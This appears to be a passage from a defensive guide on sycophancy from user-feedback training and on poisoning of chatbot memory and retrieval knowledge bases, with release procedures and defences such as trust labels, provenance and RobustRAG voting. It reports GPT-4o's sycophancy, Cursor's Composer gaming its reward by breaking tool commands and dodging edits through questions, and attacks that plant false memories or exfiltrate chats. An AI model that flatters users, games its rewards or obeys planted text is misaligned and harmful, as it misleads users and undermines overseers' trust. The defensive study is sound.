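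*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Days later, on 2 May, OpenAI gave a fuller account that attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes, which it called an early assessment. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Blaming the thumbs-up button alone would therefore be too simple.

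The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some updates with volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

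Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Better release tests can keep a flattering model from being released, but the next update will also tend to flatter users if the rewards stay the same.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor retrains on users' reactions much more often than OpenAI did. Jackson and colleagues describe an A/B test of its coding model, Composer. In the test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and its response time fell by 10.3% after this training.

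Whether users keep an edit is better evidence of its quality than whether they say thanks, because even a polite programmer will delete code that doesn't work. Cursor had already trained its code-completion model on a similar signal, whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer still learned ways to get better scores without doing better work, such as the broken tool commands described in the first section. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. Its expected score for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. While Cursor discarded examples with broken commands, a broken command scored 0, so training favoured breaking the command. When Cursor began counting broken commands as failures, they scored −1, which made trying the better choice.

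Cursor's solution resembles the version of the veto in which Williams and colleagues used harmful conversations as bad examples. It worked for Cursor because software can easily detect a broken command, but it works less well when the filter can't detect the bad behaviour, as with the chatbot that talked users out of booking.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, so no single question would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed the problem because it monitored how often Composer edited code and saw the rate falling. It then changed the reward.

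Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to hide from real users than from an artificial test, because people who need working code will complain. The argument is good for programming, where users can run the result, but much weaker for medical advice or database changes that the user can't check.

### A release procedure

These cases suggest the following procedure for an update trained on user data. The figures are examples.

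1. **Write fixed tests before training and keep them out of the training data.** Include situations in which the truth may displease the user, such as a failed booking or a bad business plan. Ask the same questions on behalf of a confident user and a dependent one, and compare the answers.
2. **Compare the new version with the old one** on those tests and on fresh prompts like the ones used in training. Hide from the graders which version wrote each answer, and give them the facts they need to check it. Run the bias and memorisation tests again too.
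3. **Release the update to 1% of users first.** Measure results as well as approval, such as whether bookings exist and whether users return to correct an answer.
4. **Decide in advance what will stop the release.** The list might include a rise of two percentage points in flattering answers, a repeated false claim that a task succeeded, or an expert tester's concern that nobody has investigated.
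5. **Keep the old version ready to run,** together with its system prompt and settings. Record which version wrote every answer that users rate.

The tests need enough conversations to detect a modest change. Suppose the old version flatters the user in 5% of test conversations and the new one in 8%. With 400 conversations for each version, that is 20 cases against 32, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least three percentage points about one time in twelve. With 2,000 conversations for each, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand.

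Using language models as graders makes large tests affordable, but the results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues show why graders need the relevant facts. To mark an answer about a clinic's Friday hours, for example, a grader needs to know that the clinic closes at four. A grader asked only which answer is better may prefer the more polished one, even if it is wrong.

Fixed tests will still miss behaviour that appears only with certain users, as Williams and colleagues found, so the company also needs to review real conversations from the first release. If 2% of these conversations contain harmful encouragement, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Detecting rarer problems requires much larger samples.

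Stopping rules should allow for false alarms. If a company tracks 20 unrelated measures and investigates any result bad enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. It can repeat the test before cancelling the release. The delay usually does little harm compared with giving a faulty model to everyone.

Frequent updates make it harder to choose which version to restore. OpenAI took about two days after completing its release to recognise the problem. A company releasing a new version every five hours could put out nine more in that time, each trained partly on reactions to the faulty one. It would have to restore the last version from before the fault and exclude the later feedback from training, which it could do only if it had recorded which version each rating was for.

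A first release of a few days is also too short to show how an update affects people over months. Someone who follows flattering advice to leave a job may be pleased with the advice for weeks. To look for such effects, a company could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months and compare its outcomes with those of users who got the update.

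## Controlling what users add to knowledge bases and memory

Release tests only catch problems that arrive with a new version of the model. If someone adds a false closing time for the Mill Road clinic to a knowledge base, the next person who asks may get the wrong time, even though there is no new version to test. The operator can delete the entry, though, which it can't do with a conversation the model has already been trained on.

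### How stored text reaches an answer

Retrieval searches an index of passages for those closest in meaning to the question. Splitting a document into passages in the wrong place can cause errors. If one passage ends with the heading "Fridays" and the next begins "closes at four", neither passage alone answers a question about Friday.

The lists of numbers that represent the question and a passage are called vectors. A common measure of how close the question's vector $q$ is to a passage's vector $p$ is cosine similarity:

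$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "When does Mill Road close on Friday?" has the vector (3, 4). A passage on opening hours at (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, one on holiday closures at (0, 5) scores 20/25 = 0.80, and one on parking at (4, −3) scores 0. The highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, go into the prompt.

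Similarity measures whether a passage is on topic, not whether it is true. A false entry such as "Mill Road closes at two on Fridays" would score about as high as the correct one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five false passages per question, and later attacks that needed only one.

Some memory systems insert stored information into every new chat instead of searching for relevant entries. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes an investigation which found that ChatGPT did this with a detailed summary of a user's past conversations. A false statement in such a summary can affect answers on any subject.

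### False and unwanted memories

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside material could be used to plant false memories in ChatGPT, such as that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. According to press coverage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), OpenAI closed his first report, classing the flaw as a safety issue rather than a security issue. A month later, Rehberger submitted a second demonstration, in which the ChatGPT app for macOS sent everything the user and the chatbot wrote to a server he had chosen.

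Ordinary businesses have since tried something similar for marketing. While reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to make people's AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one company sold security products. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the attempts worked.

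Microsoft says its Copilot assistant blocks known manipulation patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, behaviour people had reported earlier no longer occurred. The company also advises users to check where a link leads before letting it open an assistant, and to delete memories they don't recognise.

A memory can also be accurate but unwanted. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, and it added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay" to the picture because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. He could read and delete ChatGPT's older saved notes but not the new summary, which he could control only by turning the feature off or archiving individual chats. In August 2025 OpenAI released "project-only memory", which keeps the memory of one project out of other conversations.

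### Who may write, and where

The simplest control is to limit who can add what. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends narrow rules on what an assistant may store as the first line of defence. The clinic might use these:

| Source of the text | One user's memory | Shared knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic manager | No | Yes, after a colleague checks it |
| User, in a chat | Yes | Waiting area only |
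| Web page, email or file that the assistant reads | Only with an "untrusted" label | No |

Text in the waiting area stays out of the index, so the chatbot cannot retrieve it until an editor approves it. Approval delays honest corrections, but the clinic could shorten the delay for corrections about medicines or opening hours by reviewing them first.

The software should also keep each user's memory separate by selecting the right account before it searches for similar passages. If it searches everyone's notes and then filters out other people's, one error could show a user's insulin prescription to a stranger. Keeping memories separate matters more when an assistant can read an inbox, because its notes may then contain other people's private messages.

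For formal documents, an operator can keep a list of approved files. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this on building regulations. The list stores a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Passages from approved files all get the same trust score, while planted passages score too low to reach the model. On 78 questions about unpoisoned material, accuracy was 89.7% without the list and 92.3% with it, a difference of two questions. Every configuration that added another defence at the answer-writing stage lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy.

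A list of approved sources works for regulations, which come from a known publisher. It is less useful for a knowledge base that is supposed to learn from users, because their corrections won't come from a source on the list.

### Filters that don't cover storage

A company may filter user data in one place and leave it untouched in another. Ada's customer-service chatbot product has an "Improve" view, where staff find questions the bot handled badly. A filter can keep out of this view any questions that contain gibberish, links, profanity or sensitive information such as addresses and credit card numbers.

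However, according to Ada's *Filter sensitive or unwanted content from Answer training*, this filter doesn't remove the sensitive information from the chat, the conversation log or Ada's database. Suppose a user types, "I live at 31 Oak Lane. Can a nurse visit?" The staff improving the bot won't see the question, but the address stays in storage. If the company later builds a knowledge base from its conversation logs, the address could end up in it.

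Ada has a separate redaction feature that removes the information from the chat and dashboard and keeps it out of the database. With both features on, the question appears in the Improve view with the sensitive part removed, so staff can still learn from it. Ada always redacts credit card numbers. Companies can add other rules, but Ada warns that these depend on exact patterns and can't reliably catch names or addresses.

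An operator can test for this gap by sending a made-up address through the chatbot and then searching for it in every log, index, database and backup.

### Why screening the text isn't enough

Filters can detect many stored instructions, such as a command to ignore the user, but are much worse at detecting false facts. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the screening in Aegis, an open-source memory system that his company develops. The screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in one test set, but accepted all 360 false memories he tried to store.

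The false memories were ordinary sentences, such as one giving the wrong number of Spotify playlists. The filter could reject that sentence only if it had access to the right number, in which case the assistant wouldn't need the memory. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the stored text, yet they reduced the assistant's accuracy on 120 questions from 85.0% to 30.0%.

An entry's text reveals little about whether it was planted, so operators also record where it came from. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted entries succeeded about 80% of the time when the memory system ranked entries only by their apparent usefulness. Checking each entry's origin reduced the success rate to zero, though protection gradually weakened when attackers could forge the origin.

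Provenance can also disappear by accident. Suppose an assistant reads a false closing time on a web page and notes, "Mill Road closes at two on Fridays." If the software labels the note as the assistant's own work, the web page's claim looks trustworthy. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues for permanently recording an entry's origin when it is first written and carrying that record through every later summary. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) relies on records that the platform keeps outside the text of the memory, where a model's rewording can't change them.

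Judging an entry's trustworthiness by its text alone is risky because a false entry can score highly if it is worded confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scores each entry's content and source separately and uses the lower score, so a persuasive passage from an unknown website stays untrusted.

### Ranking by trust

A search can use these labels to prefer trusted text. Leaving aside its terms for age and usefulness, Aegis scores each memory as

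$$\text{score}=w_s\times\text{similarity}+w_t\times\text{trust}$$

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. Aegis originally set $w_s$ to 0.60 and $w_t$ to 0.15. Karunanidhi also tried 0.45 and 0.35. Here is how both settings rank four memories with invented similarities:

| Memory | Similarity | Original weights | More weight on trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True, trusted | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
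| False, untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True, untrusted | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.405 |
| Off topic, trusted | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With the original weights, the false memory ranks above the true memory that came from a trusted source. Increasing the weight on trust corrects this, but it also moves an off-topic memory above the true memory that came from an untrusted source.

Both problems appeared in the tests. Under attack, accuracy was 31.7% with the original weights, barely above the 30.0% with no defence. Giving trust more weight raised it to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then ran a test with no attack, in which the answers came from untrusted sources. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the trust ranking to 4.2% with it, because none of the memories containing an answer reached the model. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering each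 item's score, but has not tested this.

### Showing labels and enforcing them

A chatbot's model should treat stored text as information and take instructions only from the user or the operator. An operator can mark retrieved passages as outside material and tell the model not to obey commands in them, but this works only if the model complies. Software outside the model can instead block actions based on untrusted text.

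*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches on six current models. Each model acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, paying invoices and sending reports. Over five runs, each encountered 150 false or malicious items in outside documents. Motwani first showed the models a label on each memory, then also had the software enforce the labels. With enforcement, the assistant had to get the user's confirmation before acting on an untrusted detail.

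| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Done without asking the user, labels shown | Done without asking the user, labels enforced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 86% |
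| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 75% | 86% |

The last two columns come from runs without an attacker and count only requests completed correctly. Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but an operator can't be sure that the next version of a model will follow them as well. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of the bad requests, the rate rose to 15%, so enforcement still depends on people reading what they approve.

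Enforcement required the same number of extra exchanges with the user for every model, one for each genuine fact that came from outside. For example, if a supplier emailed a new bank account number, the assistant had to check it with the user. It then stored the answer as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. There were 15 such facts in 105 requests, or 14%.

Showing trust labels without enforcing them caused more problems for the more cautious models. The memory software regularly merged notes on the same topic and gave the merged note the lowest trust level of its parts, so a user's answer could become untrusted again and the assistant would repeat its question. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved the problem.

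The attacks in this experiment used fixed, simple texts, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. Real attackers would adapt, and real users would make mistakes, so there would probably be more successful attacks and more friction in actual deployments.

### Answering from each passage separately

A chatbot can also check whether its sources agree. If it reads ten passages together, one malicious passage can influence how the model interprets all the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by keeping the passages apart:

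1. Retrieve ten passages.
2. Ask the model the question ten times, each time with a single passage. It can reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
4. Discard keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. Give the model the question and the remaining keywords, without the passages, and ask for a final answer.

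Suppose two of ten passages about the clinic are false:

| Passages | Answer from each | Votes |
|---|---|---:|
| Five honest | "Four o'clock" | 5 |
| Three honest but irrelevant | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Two planted | "Two o'clock" | 2 |

With a threshold of three votes, only "four o'clock" remains. The model reads each passage separately and each counts once, so the two planted passages can give a false answer at most two votes, whatever they contain. The defence therefore doesn't have to identify which passages are false.

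RobustRAG's default threshold for short questions is lower. It is

$$\mu=\min(0.2n,\,3)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer. Here $n$ is 7 and the threshold is 1.4, so both closing times would pass. Even if all ten passages produced answers, the threshold would be 2, and a false answer with two votes would still get through. An operator who wants protection against two planted passages has to raise it. Using $0.4n$ would give 2.8 in this example, enough to exclude "two o'clock".

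Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one planted passage among ten. With no attack, Mistral-7B, a small model, answered 69% of questions about recent news correctly using ordinary retrieval and 71% using RobustRAG. When the researchers planted false passages, the model gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions with ordinary retrieval and 15% with RobustRAG. They also proved that RobustRAG would answer 38% of the questions correctly no matter what one planted passage contained.

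### When voting fails

Suppose the clinic's own notice is the only genuine passage that gives its Friday hours, and an attacker has planted two false passages. With a fixed threshold of three, neither answer passes, so the chatbot can't say when the clinic closes. With the default formula, $n$ is 3 and the threshold is 0.6, so both answers pass, but the false one has more votes.

This may be common for local or specialised facts. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that most questions in one of its collections had no more than five relevant honest passages. Xiang and colleagues point out that no method relying only on the retrieved text is dependable unless the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. One approved notice from the manager is better evidence of the clinic's hours than any number of votes.

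Voting also fails when no single passage contains the answer. To answer "Can I see Dr Khan after three on Friday?", a chatbot needs both the opening hours and the doctor's timetable. HotpotQA, a set of test questions, often requires combining facts this way. In *TRIS* (2026), RobustRAG reduced attack success on HotpotQA to 1%, but at that strict setting it answered only 5% of questions correctly when there was no attack.

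Honest sources can repeat the same error. If ten websites copy one outdated timetable, the old closing time gets ten votes. An operator who knows where each passage originated can give each original source one vote, which also stops an attacker from gaining votes by planting copies.

### Newer defences and what they cost

RobustRAG loses information when it reduces answers to keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but then uses a language model to find which answers contradict one another. It selects the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of documents the search engine ranked higher. The chatbot then reads those documents in full.

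ReliabilityRAG helped most with long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, another model scored them 81 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval, 61 with RobustRAG and 80 with ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG prefers higher-ranked documents, which makes sense for web search, where reaching the top is difficult, but less sense in a small knowledge base where anyone can write a passage that closely matches a question.

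*ShieldRAG* (2026) gets an answer from each document, then rewrites the question around each candidate answer and searches again for more evidence. This could help when the first search misses most of the legitimate passages, but not when only one exists.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate model to measure how each passage would shift its internal state, and drop passages that shift it differently from the majority. They compared several defences on HotpotQA using Mistral-7B, with one planted passage among ten:

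| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack | Attack success | Seconds per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73% | 38% | 60% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 57% | 30% | 3.62 |
| AstuteRAG (compares passages with the model's own knowledge) | 68% | 67% | 17% | 2.13 |
| TrustRAG (removes suspicious clusters, then checks for conflicts) | 68% | 68% | 17% | 2.60 |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 63% | 9% | 1.16 |

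Each defence reduced accuracy when there was no attack. RAGSentinel also relies on most passages being accurate. Once four or more of the ten passages were false, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

RobustRAG took about seven times as long as ordinary retrieval here. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with different hardware and settings. *RAGuard* (2026), which also queries the model about each passage, needs up to six times the usual computation for five passages.

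Published results may make such defences look better than they are. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations and found that 12 didn't report how many harmless documents the defence removed at the setting it would use in practice. In their own tests, a contradiction check like ReliabilityRAG's removed 42% of harmless documents.

Many test attacks also contained a feature that made them easy to catch. When Kumar and Sahaym removed this feature from one set of attacks, the filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* missed 76% of the planted passages, up from 19%. The search still retrieved 93% of the planted passages. Operators should therefore test a defence on false passages written in the style of their own documents, and count how many legitimate passages it removes.

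### Expiry, audits and removal by source

Some false entries will get past every check, so the operator also needs ways to find and remove them. Expiry limits how long an unnoticed entry can do harm. A holiday notice should expire after the holiday, but regular opening hours should be reviewed instead of deleted. Motwani's software deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, which removed some genuine facts along with the false ones. With enforcement on and no attacker, 1% to 7% of requests needed a detail that was missing from memory, though some models had never saved the detail.

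Audits are meant to find bad entries before users do. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends monitoring memories after the assistant writes them. *CleanBase* (2026) scans a whole knowledge base for malicious documents and, in its own tests, gave the best balance between stopping attacks and keeping answers useful. Ordinary test questions might not depend on the documents a scan wrongly removes, so the paper also sampled harmless documents that the scanners had flagged. A clinic could run a similar check by asking its chatbot about every document an audit deleted.

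If a user reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the text that led to it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats this tracing as a separate stage of defence, which requires a log of the passages the chatbot used for each answer.

Deleting the original document may not be enough. Suppose an email with the false closing time leads the assistant to write a note, which the software merges with two others and then summarises. The false time is now in the email, the note, the merged note and the summary. If every entry lists all the sources that influenced it, the operator can search for the email's ID and remove all four.

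At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained in memory, depending on the model, compared with none when there were source records.

Removing everything from one source can also delete honest text. Motwani's software labelled notes by session, so a genuine fact would disappear if the assistant had noted it in the same session as a false one. Recording the source of each sentence would reduce this loss. The operator can also keep the original notes and, after removing the email, use the remaining sources to rebuild the merged note and the summary.
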